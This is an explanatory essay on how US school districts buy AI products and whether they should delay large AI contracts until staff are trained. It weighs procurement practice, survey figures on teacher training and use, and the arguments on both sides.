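# Should schools delay large AI contracts and train staff first?

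## How school districts buy AI, and what staff capacity means

Public schools in the United States belong to school districts, local public bodies that run groups of schools, employ the teachers and sign most of the contracts. In most places voters elect a board to govern the district, and the board hires a superintendent to manage it. Districts have bought technology for decades, from classroom computers to the learning management systems that teachers use to set and collect work. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, companies have also offered them generative AI, software that produces text, images or speech on request. Some of these offers are for a few licences at one school. A large AI contract covers the whole district and usually lasts several years. Educators disagree about whether districts should sign such contracts now or first spend the money and time on their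 staff.

### From need to renewal

Procurement is how a public body chooses, contracts for and pays for a product. The rules vary with state law and board policy, but a large purchase is supposed to begin with a need. Sequeira (2026), in *Schools Spend Billions on AI*, describes how the schools of Sumner County, Tennessee, started from middle-school reading scores that had stopped rising. Often, though, vendors pitch their products before a district has identified a need. Altavena (2026), in *The Ed Tech Email Flood*, asked five superintendents to share the sales emails they received on one day in March, which came to 90 messages from 79 companies. One of the five, Wendy Birhanzel of the Harrison School District in Colorado Springs, had in a single day received separate pitches for collecting data on students, employees and visitors, though she needed no more data collection of any kind.

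A district must usually invite competition for purchases above a price set by state law. It publishes a request for proposals (RFP), which describes what it wants and how it will score the replies. Vendors answer with prices and a plan, and a committee of staff ranks them, often after a demonstration. The district can skip this process for cheaper products, which a principal can often buy from the school's own budget. A district can also join a contract that a state or a purchasing cooperative has already put out to bid. *AI Early Adopters* (Dusseault, Haderlein and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Center on Reinventing Public Education, gives the example of Utah, which has negotiated statewide contracts and prices for AI tools and checks their privacy terms centrally.

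Lawyers and technology staff then examine the favoured product. In most cases, Sequeira reports, the vendor must sign a data processing agreement (the terms on which it may hold and use student records), fill in a security questionnaire and pass legal, privacy and security reviews. Allentown, a large urban district in Pennsylvania, also requires that chat logs remain the district's property and that the vendor neither sell student data nor train AI models on it. These checks determine whether a product is safe enough to use, but not whether students learn more with it. Federal guidance offers four tiers of evidence for judging learning, but Altavena notes that it leaves out data collection and privacy, so a district has to assess safety and learning separately.

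Staff present the winning vendor at a public meeting, where the board votes. The contract sets the number of students or employees covered, the price, the training included, and what happens to the data when the contract ends.

Contracts run for several years because both sides want them to. The vendor gets predictable income and will usually cut the yearly price in return. The district holds the price steady, avoids a new RFP every spring and spreads out startup costs, which can be larger than the licence fee suggests. Curtis Finch, who leads the Deer Valley district in Phoenix, told Altavena that changing systems there means training 4,000 people and "takes years to get everybody up to speed". That effort is a reason to sign for longer, but it also makes leaving hard.

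Public bodies mostly budget one year at a time, and many states limit a board's power to commit money from future budgets. Contracts therefore commonly include a non-appropriation clause, which lets the district leave without penalty at the end of the current year if the next year's budget does not fund the agreement. Under a four-year contract at $500,000 a year, the district owes the first $500,000 and owes each later payment only if the board budgets for it. The clause protects against a shortage of money, so a district that is only disappointed with a product may not be able to use it. Some contracts also bar a district that uses the clause from then buying a similar product from another vendor.

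Each year after signing, the district decides whether to keep paying. Renewing a product takes far less work than buying one, because it is already in the budget, which may be one reason products pile up. Instructure, which makes the learning management system Canvas, found that districts had access to an average of 3,001 digital tools, but students and educators used an average of four. Sequeira relays these figures, which come from Canvas's records of more than 12.6 million users. Instructure could gain if districts consolidate their tools, but so large a gap is hard to dismiss.

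### Three kinds of AI purchase

Much of the AI sold to schools comes from start-ups that do not make the underlying model. MagicSchool and SchoolAI, for instance, add lesson templates, filters and teacher controls to larger companies' models, which they pay to use. A district that signs with one of these start-ups therefore also depends on at least one other company. Los Angeles paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, a start-up that later filed for bankruptcy.

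A district can instead buy a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot, directly from a large technology firm. The supplier is unlikely to go out of business, but it designed the product for everybody, so teachers have to do more of the work of fitting it to their lessons. ASU Preparatory Academy, a Phoenix network of charter schools (publicly funded but run independently of the local district), gave every teacher a ChatGPT account and then surveyed them on what they knew and needed, according to *AI Early Adopter Districts* (Dusseault, Sims and Berardino, 2025). Dusseault, Haderlein and colleagues describe a second, unnamed district that hosts its own secure platform, where staff and students can use several companies' models, so the district doesn't depend on a single company.

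AI also arrives through updates to software the district already has. A vendor can add an assistant to its gradebook or office suite without an RFP or a board vote. The district's only decision may be whether to switch the feature off, if someone notices it. Chicago began blocking unapproved outside AI products from its network in December 2025, but such a block would not by itself catch a new feature in a product the district had already approved.

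Each of these can involve student-facing AI, which students use themselves, or teacher-facing AI, which only staff use. Many of the early-adopting districts that Dusseault, Sims and Berardino studied began with tools for teachers, partly because they worried less about student data with those.

### What staff capacity means

Staff capacity is what teachers and district staff know how to do and have time for. For AI, it covers teaching, evaluating products, and running or discontinuing them. Different people usually do these jobs.

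Teachers need to set work that still makes students think when AI is available, check what a tool produces, and know when to keep AI out of a lesson. They need these skills even in a district that has bought no AI, because students can use a chatbot at home.

A few people in a district's central office judge products by reading privacy terms, testing vendors' claims and asking for evidence. Mark Schneider of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, told Sequeira that there is "always an asymmetry" between what providers know and what districts know. A district's size makes a large difference. Deer Valley, with 31,000 students, has a technology team that can question developers about whether a product will fit its systems. Chris Ryan, who spent decades in education technology sales, told Altavena about a rural Texas superintendent who had to leave a sales call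 to drive the school bus. Even in 22 districts that had moved early on AI, leaders told Dusseault, Sims and Berardino about limited capacity to vet tools and a kind of decision paralysis.

Once a product is installed, someone has to connect it to student records, answer teachers' questions and check whether anyone uses it. Someone must also be able to end its use, which means noticing in time that it has failed, recovering the data and moving teachers to something else. Birhanzel's district, which has 12,000 students, once backed out of a contract after a data company failed even to transfer the district's data to its service.

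"Train staff first" can mean different things, depending on who gets the training. A workshop on writing prompts helps with teaching but doesn't help the person who must read a vendor's privacy terms.

*AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) gives a reason why staff capacity should matter to results. It separates adoption, which happens when teachers start using AI, from integration, which happens when the school trains them, writes policies, guides students and changes its routines. In its model, a school that adopts AI gains Λ + B − C. Λ is the value that teachers get with no help from the school, such as quicker lesson planning. B is the further benefit of integration, and C is its cost, including teachers' time. Teachers will take up AI whenever Λ is positive, but the school will go no further if the first step of training or policy costs more than it returns. The model also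 assumes that integration yields more as AI improves, which would make trained staff more valuable with each new AI model. The paper's survey does not test this assumption directly.

### Spending, use and training in 2026

Market-research firms supply most of the spending figures. Grand View Research, whose estimates Sequeira cites, put revenue in the whole US education technology market at almost $48 billion in 2024. It put revenue from AI in education at about $2.5 billion in 2025 and expects that figure to pass $15 billion by 2033. These market totals do not show what districts pay. Campos and Singleton come closer with a survey of 1,254 principals, conducted between December 2025 and February 2026 and weighted to represent the country's schools. About 76% of schools had no licence or contract for AI tutoring, and 67% had not used federal pandemic relief money for AI.

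Teachers have not waited for district contracts to start using generative AI. In the same survey, 90% of principals recalled that teachers at their school were using it by June 2025, compared with 6% for June 2022. ChatGPT was by far the most common tool, and products made for schools, such as MagicSchool, were in single digits. Estimates of the share of individual teachers using AI are lower and vary. The pollster Gallup found that 59% of educators used AI tools last year, and 64% of those users said that it freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them, as Brenan (2026) reports in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, put the share of teachers at 85% for the 2024–25 school year, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). Use is unlikely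 to have fallen by nearly a third in a year, so the difference probably lies in whom the pollsters asked and what they counted as use. Educators' use held steady over the past year, according to Langreo (2026) in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*.

Professional development on AI, meaning training for working teachers, has spread quickly but remains limited. In *Teacher AI Training Is Rising Fast*, Langreo (2025) reports that the research centre of the newspaper Education Week found that 50% of teachers had attended at least one session on AI by autumn 2025, up from 42% a year earlier. By November 2026 most educators had received some training, according to Langreo (2026) in *Teachers Pinpoint What’s Missing in Professional Development About AI*. These figures include people who attended only one session. When the centre surveyed teachers, principals and district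 leaders in October 2025, 44% had received no training, 29% had attended once, 19% had attended more than once, and 8% had ongoing training (Education Week, 2026). Dusseault, Haderlein and colleagues put the share of teachers with substantial training at only 2%. In a February and March survey of 651 teachers, 13% were not at all eager to learn about bringing AI into their teaching and 24% were only slightly eager, according to Education Week (2026).

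Rules for using AI are less common than workshops. Gallup surveyed 2,069 public-school teachers in the same months and found that 18% had formal guidance from administrators on using AI, 48% had only informal guidance such as conversations, and 34% had none, as Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*. On grading and feedback, where mistakes directly affect students, 58% had no guidance.

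Poorer districts are less likely to train teachers on AI. RAND, a research organisation that surveys district leaders, found that the share of districts providing this training rose from 23% in 2023 to 48% in 2024, but the 2024 share was 67% among low-poverty districts and 39% among high-poverty ones, K-12 Dive reported. Based on districts' plans, RAND projected that nearly all low-poverty districts and about six in ten high-poverty districts would have trained teachers by autumn 2025, Education Week (2025) reported. In May 2026, Dusseault, Haderlein and colleagues put the shares at 87% for low-poverty districts and 62% for high-poverty ones. Because the 62% figure is so close to RAND's projection, it may reflect what poorer districts planned rather than what they did.

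To find the cause of the gap, Campos and Singleton scored schools on an index of integration that combined training, policies, tools and several other measures. Schools with more disadvantaged students scored lower, but the difference was modest. Schools one standard deviation higher in disadvantage scored 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely schools spread around the average). District size accounted for about 36% of the difference, and spending per student added almost nothing. Principals' beliefs, their budgets and the barriers they named did not account for it. A small district has nobody to spare for writing policy and vetting vendors, which fits the story of the superintendent and the school bus, although a correlation cannot prove that short staffing causes the gap.

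### What help states give with buying

A district without this capacity might turn to its state. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, read the 1,539 pages of AI guidance that 35 states and Puerto Rico have issued for schools and recorded which topics each document covers. The coverage looks good, at least by topic. They found something on evaluating vendors in 83% of the documents, concrete steps such as procurement or implementation in 78%, professional development in 92% and funding in 47%.

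But the coding was yes or no, so a single sentence counted as much as a complete checklist. Memon and colleagues judged that many states give no practical advice on vetting a vendor, buying a product or evaluating it afterwards. Montana, Michigan and North Carolina do provide scoring rubrics that districts can use without changes. Rhode Island advises districts to write a maximum price into AI contracts because the price of models keeps changing. The documents rarely specify who should lead professional development, who should attend or what it should achieve. Only a third directly address technology staff, who would do much of the vetting. North Carolina takes the strongest position on sequence, urging districts to train all staff and students before they invest in tools.

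People disagree about whether that order is right. Their dispute is about when to buy AI, which is a separate question from the pauses on use that New York City and Los Angeles announced in September 2026. Some educators and researchers think districts should delay large AI contracts and spend first on the staff who will teach with AI, choose it and manage it. Others argue that waiting harms students and teachers more than a bad purchase would. A third group wants districts to buy now, but only in small amounts and on terms that let them stop.

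## The case for training staff before signing

The case for training staff first comes from a New York parent, researchers who study school technology, and a think tank that writes memos for the federal and state governments. Each makes only part of the case, which has five premises.

1. AI has already upset homework and assessment, even in districts that have bought none. Students have an "undetectable homework-completion engine in their pockets", writes Tim Requarth, a science writer and the New York parent, in *Schools Don't Need an AI Plan. They Need a Teacher Support Plan* (2026), an essay that the National Education Policy Center republished.
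2. No product repairs this, but teachers who redesign their lessons can. Eric Hudson, a former teacher who advises schools on learning design, said on a panel with Requarth that if you treat AI as an assault on current lessons, "you invest in people".
3. A district that does not understand AI cannot judge a sales pitch. Many districts "lack the capacity to evaluate vendor efficacy claims", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* (2026).
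4. Staff who are not ready leave new tools unused. After years of disappointing school technology, Casagrande (2026), in *AI is now part of the edtech stack*, concludes that "the constraint was never the tool" but the missing training and routines around it.
5. AI products keep improving, so a buyer who waits loses little. Stephen Aguilar of the University of Southern California, a former developer of education technology, urged districts to slow down because "there's no rush" in The Markup's *California's Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals* (2024).

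A district should therefore train its staff before it signs a large contract.

Few people in education dispute that AI has upset assessment. Stanford SCALE's *AI Challenges Core Assumptions in Education* reports that speakers at a Stanford summit in February 2026 called it a crisis, because a finished project no longer shows how a student learned. The Carnegie Foundation considers it a misdiagnosis to restrict AI or "AI-proof" assignments, and wants schools to redesign the work. The supporters of AI in schools interviewed for CRPE's *Getting Beyond the Lightbulb Stage* (2026) mostly blamed its slow progress on a lack of vision and poor classroom use rather than on the technology, though they also blamed developers' incentives.

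But even if teachers urgently need help, a district could still be right to buy. To justify training first, supporters have to show either that a district with untrained staff will buy badly or that buying detracts from training.

### Requarth's complaint about New York

The New York City Department of Education (2026), which runs the country's largest school system, published preliminary guidance on AI in March and invited comments until 8 May. The guidance sorts uses of AI into traffic-light categories. For example, staff may use AI to draft messages but not to monitor students' behaviour. The guidance also sets out ten steps for vetting a vendor's product.

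Requarth describes a hypothetical ninth-grade English teacher whose essay assignments stopped working in early 2023. Half the class hands in essays written by a chatbot, and detection software only starts an arms race with software that disguises them. Requarth complains that the city offers this teacher a document about who submits approval requests and which data agreements vendors must sign. The department says it cannot govern what students do with AI at home. Requarth accepts this but argues that the city does control the curriculum, the assignments and the school day, and should change them because students use AI at home.

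The complaint is strong but a little unfair. Even the hostile *But our deal with the devil will be a good one* (Remapping Debate, 2026) acknowledged that the department had promised a fuller "playbook" within about three months, with guidance on homework, academic integrity and cognitive offloading (letting a machine do one's thinking). New York was dealing with purchases before teaching, the order Requarth objects to, but it still planned to address teaching. Requarth's own story also gives a reason to have rules for purchases. Requarth learned that the family's son was using an AI reading tutor, Amira, only when the boy mentioned it over dinner. A better approval process, with notice to parents, would have helped. By September the city had discontinued more than 38 classroom programs, including Amira, or switched off their AI features, according to BetaNYC's *NYC paused AI in its classrooms*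 (2026).

Requarth proposes matching every dollar spent on buying AI with a dollar for helping teachers redesign their teaching. This does not require any delay. It also fits the argument badly. If the trouble comes from AI outside school, teachers need the same help whether their district spends $10 million on AI or nothing, but the rule would not require a district that buys no AI to spend anything on that help. The proposal works better as a minimum for districts that have already decided to buy.

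### Who has to understand AI

Some bad purchases have little to do with teachers' skills. The Markup reported that San Diego's school board approved a contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin without discussion, in a single vote with more than 70 other items. Apparently nobody on the board knew that the contract included a tool that suggested grades for students' writing. Training every teacher in the city would not have prevented this, because someone on the board or its staff needed to ask what the contract included.

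Officials do not need much expertise to question a vendor. Aguilar thinks they need to know their own policy, know what they want from the contract, and treat a vendor's failure to answer their questions in plain English as a warning. *Don't Sign an AI Contract for Your District Without Asking These Questions* (Noguera and Irfan, 2026) offers a list of questions to start from. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using existing conferences and licence renewals to train superintendents, senior officials and board members to recognise overpromising and resist buying too early. All this is a good reason to prepare a few dozen people before signing, but it does little to justify delaying a contract until thousands of teachers have been trained.

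Small districts often have nobody to spare even for that. Alix Gallagher of Policy Analysis for California Education told The Markup that the state or trusted nonprofits should help identify reliable tools. California districts already share some of the work, according to Sequeira. Vendors sign one blanket privacy agreement, and any district can look up which vendors have signed. Elsewhere the state may add to the pressure. In George Mason University's *District Leaders Navigate AI Governance and Equity on Uneven Ground*, a Virginia district chief complained that the state encouraged schools to use AI without real guidance on the security, ethical and legal problems they would be responsible for.

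Still, some faults show up only in a classroom. Janice Mak of Arizona State University told Sequeira that a middle-school teacher trying out an AI tool noticed it was misreading English learners and penalising them unfairly. A state reviewer could easily have missed that. Leslie Eaves of the Southern Regional Education Board, which advises 16 states, wants adults to test any tool before students use it. Both points support preparing teachers before a school signs a large contract, but that preparation has to include using the product.

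### A readiness test before the money

The most developed plan for putting staff first is the Federation of American Scientists' memo *AI Implementation is Essential Education Infrastructure*. In July 2025 the US Department of Education issued guidance on spending federal funds on AI. The Federation proposes a readiness assessment before any of that money goes out. Recipients would have to show that they had prepared their teachers, had adequate equipment and networks, and had set up ways for staff to learn from one another and rules for handling data. The department would write model benchmarks, and each state would adapt them. The money would then pay for training and technical help as well as tools. The Federation bases its case partly on an estimate that 65% of education software licences go unused.

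Even if waiting does little harm, a district needs a way to decide when to stop, and a readiness test provides one. The district buys when its staff are prepared, whatever vendors are about to release. A district that followed Aguilar's August 2024 advice not to rush can now choose among much better products, but next year's will presumably be better again, so a district that waits for improvement never has a reason to stop. Aguilar also warns that different versions of a model can give different results, which means that evaluation never finishes.

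The test could go wrong in two ways. One indicator the memo suggests is completion of AI training, which a district can achieve through attendance alone. A second memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Building Human Infrastructure to Mitigate AI Fairness Harms in K-12 Education*, criticises this sort of box-checking. The test would also favour districts that have already trained their teachers, which are mostly the richer ones. The Federation proposes regional centres and extra support for districts with less capacity, but this would work only if the support arrived before the test.

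### What a delayed contract would pay for

Supporters often talk as if a district could pay for training with the money it saves by not buying AI. Los Angeles offers a way to check. Its school district paid about $3 million for a chatbot before shelving it, and it expects 378,000 students in 2026–27, according to LAist's *LAUSD students head back to school*. At about the national average of 15 students per teacher, that implies some 25,000 teachers. A coach, an experienced teacher who works alongside others in their classrooms, might cost $120,000 a year. That may be low, since one school in the Los Angeles Unified School District's *School Budget Summary* for 2025–26 has $4.07 million for 25.45 teaching and coaching posts, or about $160,000 each.

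| Use of $3 million | What it buys for 25,000 teachers |
|---|---|
| Coaches at $120,000 | 25 for one year, or one for every 1,000 teachers |
| Coaches at $160,000 | About 19 for one year, or one for every 1,330 teachers |
| Paid time for every teacher to train | About one hour each |
| Specialists at $120,000 to vet products | Five people for five years |

If 25 coaches each made two half-day visits every school day, they would see about a third of teachers once. The money would end after a year. Spread evenly, it comes to $120 a teacher. The district's annual budget was $18.8 billion, according to LAist's *With costs rising and relief money gone, LAUSD taps reserves*.

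Delaying a bigger contract would free more money, but only a very big one would pay for coaching. A coach with 50 teachers could visit each of them about seven times a year for $2,400 a teacher, or $160 a student, compared with about $8 a student for the chatbot. Some AI products now cost tens of millions of dollars, but even $30 million in a single year would pay for only about half of that coaching in a district as large as Los Angeles.

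Districts already have money for training, too. The federal Title II-A programme gives them about $2 billion a year, or a little over $600 per public-school teacher, though they spend some of it on other things. The Federation of American Scientists finds that money for professional learning often goes on one-off workshops about a particular product. Spending it on coaches instead would help teachers more than cancelling a contract the size of the chatbot's, and districts could do it without delaying any contract.

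The last row of the table is the exception. For the price of the chatbot, Los Angeles could have hired five people to read contracts, test products and follow their use for five years. A team like that would transform most central offices. Education Week reported that outside experts thought the district had not clearly defined the problem the chatbot was meant to solve and had picked an inexperienced vendor. Such a team might have caught both mistakes.

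### Money or attention

The argument is stronger if the scarce resource is time. If a teaching post costs $160,000 a year and the school year has 180 days, one day of every Los Angeles teacher's time costs about $22 million, seven times what the chatbot cost. Any product meant for every classroom takes some of that time, because teachers have to learn it, fit it into lessons and deal with problems. They do this in the same few training days they might have used to rework their essay assignments.

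Casagrande describes how, before generative AI, states paid good game designers to build tools that would help teenagers explore careers. Few 15-year-olds logged on to plan their future unprompted, so schools had to find time in the day and pay coaches to take students through the programs. In a blog, the education professor Trainin (2026) makes the same point about support for teachers. A keynote to a gymnasium full of people "who have four other things on their minds" changes little, but having someone work beside teachers over a long period helps. Trainin recommends access, time and permission.

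Better products could reduce the need for some of this training. In a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools that Casagrande cites, 96% of students tried an AI tutor, but they used it after only 17% of their mistakes. Casagrande concludes that adults must teach students how to use such tools. But in a companion experiment, students did better after mistakes when the software made them slow down and review their work. A vendor can make that kind of change without training anybody.

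If attention is what matters, the price of a contract is a poor guide to whether it should wait. A free product that asks every teacher to change how they teach could harm training more than an expensive one that only the payroll office uses. Delay also doesn't necessarily protect attention, because AI features will keep arriving in software the district already has, as the California superintendent Jerry Almendarez points out in *What Was the Leading Indicator?*, and someone must still look for them. And if AI saves teachers more hours than it takes them to learn, protecting their attention becomes a reason to buy it.

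Schools that want to train staff first may also not know what to teach them. Justin Reich, who directs the Teaching Systems Lab at MIT, has interviewed nearly 100 teachers about AI, and all of them asked for policy and professional development. In *How to Make Purposeful Decisions About Generative AI in Your School* (Boryga, 2025), Reich says an honest school leader has "no idea" what either should contain. Reich's survey suggested that only about one teacher in 20 had received really good training or worked in a school with a really good policy. Philipp Kann, a secondary-school teacher in Germany, complained in a letter to Education Week that technology companies often run the training themselves, and that the independent experts who should run it do not yet exist. A district that delayed a contract for a year could therefore have its staff trained by a company competing for that contract.

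Some training plans do exist. *Considerations for Designing AI Professional Learning for Educators* (2026), from the Southern Regional Education Board (SREB), describes four phases in which staff become aware of AI, explore it, apply it to learning and then refine what they do. PACE, Gallagher's research centre, recommends that teachers work together over a long period to study AI's risks and classroom effects, and that districts use what the teachers learn to write policy. Neither plan requires a large contract, but both depend on teachers having some AI to work with.

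### How far supporters would go

Most of those who want to train first expect to buy something eventually. Trainin would start by giving teachers AI tools, because they cannot guide students through something they have not tried, so ["teacher access and teacher learning have to come first"]. Hudson's advice to "invest in people" also involves using AI. In a session for a training organisation, recorded in AI for Education's *Four Priorities for Human-Centered AI in Schools*, Hudson recommended hands-on, playful practice with AI and training led by colleagues. Hudson has run professional learning for hundreds of schools and so has an interest in this advice, though it may still be right. The Hechinger Report's *Educators have the tools but not the training or ethical framework* takes the mildest position, that schools should build the framework alongside the tools and delay only large-scale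 use.

Others doubt that AI belongs in most lessons. Requarth would teach students about it in something like a driver's education course and otherwise keep it out, borrowing the educator Andrew Cantarutti's idea of schools as "walled gardens" where children learn to concentrate. Requarth suggests that a school may need only "a teacher, a room, and something difficult to think about or do". Eng (2026) asks in *4 Questions We Must Answer Before Bringing AI Into the Classroom* whether a tool supports students' knowledge, effort, independent reasoning and contact with other people. If it does not clearly do so, "the default should be to leave it out". Reich thinks judging what AI produces takes knowledge of the subject, which schools already teach, so the best response might be to keep teaching it well.

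For these sceptics, training need not lead to a purchase, because well-prepared teachers might reasonably advise their district never to sign. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *Problems with the NYC Dept. of Education's AI Guidance* goes further and encourages New Yorkers to ask for a two-year moratorium on both using and buying AI in schools while the city works out protections for students.

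## The case for buying now

Supporters of AI in schools think two years is far too long to wait. They believe even New York's one-year pause will harm students, according to Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids no AI until high school* (2026). Many of these supporters have a stake in the decision because they sell AI products or advice to schools, train teachers, depend on grants, or are officials defending a choice they have already made. Several of their arguments are still good, but most are arguments against doing nothing, and a district can do a great deal without signing a large contract.

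### Use without a contract

Teachers and students use AI even when their district doesn't buy any. They use consumer products on personal accounts, under terms that nobody at the district has read. "The choice isn't AI or no AI. It's guided or ungoverned AI," a district leader says in *How one district is setting guardrails around AI innovation* (Ward, 2026).

A teacher who wants help writing a learning plan for a child with dyslexia might paste the child's records into a personal chatbot account. No district agreement would limit what the vendor may do with those records, and the teacher may break student privacy law without knowing it. If the district has a contract, its data processing agreement sets those limits. Bellwether's *The Leading Indicator* (2026), a newsletter from a nonprofit that advises education organisations, urged teachers in August to use only tools their district supports,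 even when another product claims to protect student data.

Students may also lose some protection. Merod (2026) reports in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* that Los Angeles used to let students aged 13 or over use approved AI tools once they had taken digital citizenship lessons and reviewed the district's rules. The district's pause ended that arrangement. Students can still open ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude on their own phones, as the blogger Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, and they need no lessons to do so.

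Leaders in education technology made similar complaints when New York and Los Angeles announced their pauses. Jean-Claude Brizard, who has led the nonprofit Digital Promise, told K-12 Dive that banning AI in tools was like asking someone to "remove added sugar in your food". Another critic said New York was not honouring a recent federal letter that distinguishes classroom technology from recreational screen time. The letter, however, leaves such policies to states and districts. ClassCloud, a vendor, recommended in its newsletter that a layer of software controlled by the district sit between AI companies and students. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reports that others feared more districts would copy the pauses. Brizard's remedy was to train adults to guide students, which people who want to delay contracts also recommend.

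Those people can accept most of this and still not buy. An approved product protects only the data people put into it, not what students type into chatbots on their phones. A district can also control what its schools use without paying for anything new. Portland's school board voted unanimously in June to stop buying generative AI software until staff had listed what was already in use, according to Whiteboard Advisors' *What We're Reading* (2026).

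Approval can also offer less protection than it seems to. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) reports that New York City had previously allowed all of the programs it flagged in September, including a chatbot developed by its own Education Department. Several companies insisted that their products did not use the kind of AI that the new policy prohibits. If they are right, the country's largest district could not reliably tell which of its approved products used that kind of AI.

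The privacy argument is strongest for teachers because they handle other people's records and, as employees, have more reason than teenage students to use the tool the school provides. An assistant with a good data agreement is a sensible early purchase for them, but the purchase need not be large.

### Learning by using AI

Supporters of buying now doubt that a district can prepare its staff first and give them AI afterwards. A workshop can warn teachers that chatbots make things up, but they will probably remember it better after watching one invent a quotation from the novel their class is reading. Bellwether's June issue adds that many adults in education still picture AI as a free tool they tried more than a year ago, which gives them a skewed idea of what it can do now.

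Too many rules, or unclear ones, can also keep teachers from practising. One person interviewed by CRPE said young people use AI all the time, while educators "don't feel safe or empowered to innovate". *AI Policies Should Leave Room for Teachers and Students to Mess Up* (Peetz Stephens, 2024) reports superintendents' view that policies should set clear expectations but allow for mistakes. In April 2026, another superintendent told Education Week's Market Brief, which covers the business of selling to schools, that too much policy work had delayed the use of AI.

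Teachers need an AI tool to practise on, but a training course could use a few dozen accounts instead of a platform for the whole district. OpenAI and Anthropic announced versions of their assistants for educators in the summer of 2026. Students can also start later than staff. Lightspeed Systems reports that the Temple district in Texas introduced AI over several years and prepared its staff before its students. Other districts told the company that blocking AI at first gave them time to develop training, although students still found ways to use it. Lightspeed sells web filters to schools, so it has a commercial reason to favour blocking.

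If teachers learn by using the tools, a district also has a reason to start small. The superintendents were right to want room for mistakes, but a mistake does less harm with 50 teachers than with 5,000. And if teachers practise mostly on one company's lesson templates, some of what they learn won't help much when the district changes vendor.

### Who waits and who does not

When one district delays, students in others keep using AI. New York's pause covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of its enrolment, Education Week reported. Chicago and Clark County, Nevada, still allow district-approved tools, and Miami-Dade has given students AI in one of the country's largest rollouts, according to Oliveira's *New York and Los Angeles Ban Student-Facing AI (For Now)*. Access also differs between families, because some can pay for a better model or a tutor who knows how to use one.

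*How State Policy Can Help Teachers Use AI Well*, from the National Association of State Boards of Education, describes uneven access to guidance, training and tools, and poorer districts already train fewer of their teachers. Julia Rafal-Baer makes the most direct appeal for urgency, writing in GovTech that students "can't afford to wait while we figure it out". Rafal-Baer runs ILO Group, a firm that advises education leaders on strategy and stands to gain business from this urgency.

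This argument fits badly with the first one. If nearly every student already has a chatbot, a district doesn't close a gap in access by buying one. Bellwether even tells schools to assume that students have the most advanced models. Poorer students are more likely to lack an adult who can show them when a chatbot helps and when it does their thinking for them, and to fix that, a district has to spend on adults.

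Buying quickly could hurt the students the argument is meant to help. Several of CRPE's interviewees said that most AI products are not designed with underserved students in mind, and poorer districts are often less prepared to notice this before they sign. Vendors also use the argument about gaps. A research brief from George Mason University found that they press districts to buy AI so that they do not fall behind other districts.

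Part of the case for buying now is still sound. Companies usually reserve their best models, or higher usage limits, for paying customers, so a district licence could give poor students the same access that richer classmates' parents already pay for. The licence would be worth buying if students learn more with the better model. In high schools, this argument is stronger than the ones most vendors make.

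### Waiting until ready

Anyone who tells a district to wait until it is ready has to explain when that will be, because access to AI models can change between monthly school board meetings. Bellwether's June issue opens with Anthropic's release of two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In less than a week, the Trump administration moved to bar noncitizens from using them, and Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer.

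Bellwether concludes that "time is not an ally" and that nobody else will plan for schools. Anthropic's two recent policy frameworks mention schools only in lists of critical infrastructure, beside hospitals and utilities. In its agenda, OpenAI asks for little more than AI literacy, access to AI and research on its effects. Some school leaders may be betting, perhaps unintentionally, that advanced AI will not matter much to schools. If they are wrong, most of the harm falls on their students. Bellwether admits that its request comes at a bad time, with test scores down over a decade, enrolment falling and parents turning against school technology.

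Officials with no product to sell have been saying much the same for years. "AI is here, and slowing down isn't an option," wrote Chris Reykdal, the head of Washington state's schools, in guidance quoted in Langreo's *8 Tips for Schools to Avoid Chaos in the Age of AI* (2024). In the same state, the Walla Walla district banned ChatGPT, then lifted the ban and trained its teachers. Its technology director admitted to being "a little bit red-faced" about the ban, according to Education Next's *AI is Officially Here, There, Everywhere, and Nowhere*. Julie Garcia, who led the San Diego district's work on AI guidelines, said the district "couldn't wait for the perfect plan" because AI changes too quickly, according to *San Diego schools navigate the AI revolution*, published by aiEDU, a nonprofit that promotes AI education.

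The best evidence for buying now is how little schools did with the time they had. Education Week found that in the summer of 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared, nearly half of educators still said their school or district had no AI policy. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) recounts that New York blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and that its chancellor was ready to embrace it by May. The city did not publish its preliminary guidance until March 2026. But for most of those three years it let schools use AI instead of waiting for finished rules, and it then had to withdraw products from classrooms days before term began.

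A veteran of the AI rollout in Broward County, Florida, told The Learning Counsel's *AI Is Not the Strategy* that conversations about privacy and transparency "cannot happen after implementation". People who want to delay can answer the objection that a delay would never end by setting an end point. New York's pause lasts one school year, during which a coalition of students, educators, parents, officials and experts will work on the city's policy, according to New York City's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). A date alone is a weak promise, since a coalition of more than 250 doctors, child development experts and advocacy groups had asked in April for a five-year pause. Portland's condition, that staff finish an inventory, is better because they can meet it and everyone can see whether they have.

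AI is changing so quickly that long contracts are also harder to defend. If a district cannot write a plan that will still make sense in three years, it probably cannot choose a product that will. A district could also follow Bellwether's own advice without buying a platform. That advice is to keep up with what the leading models can do, treat AI as one part of a larger plan for schools, and design assignments on the assumption that students have it.

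### Schools and the world outside

Even if schools managed their own use of AI perfectly, they might prepare students for a world that no longer exists. Robin Lake and Shira Haderlein of CRPE interviewed more than 50 people, including developers, funders, officials, teachers and students, to learn why AI had changed education so little. One interviewee complained that companies are rebuilding how they work while "over here in education, we're talking about chatbots".

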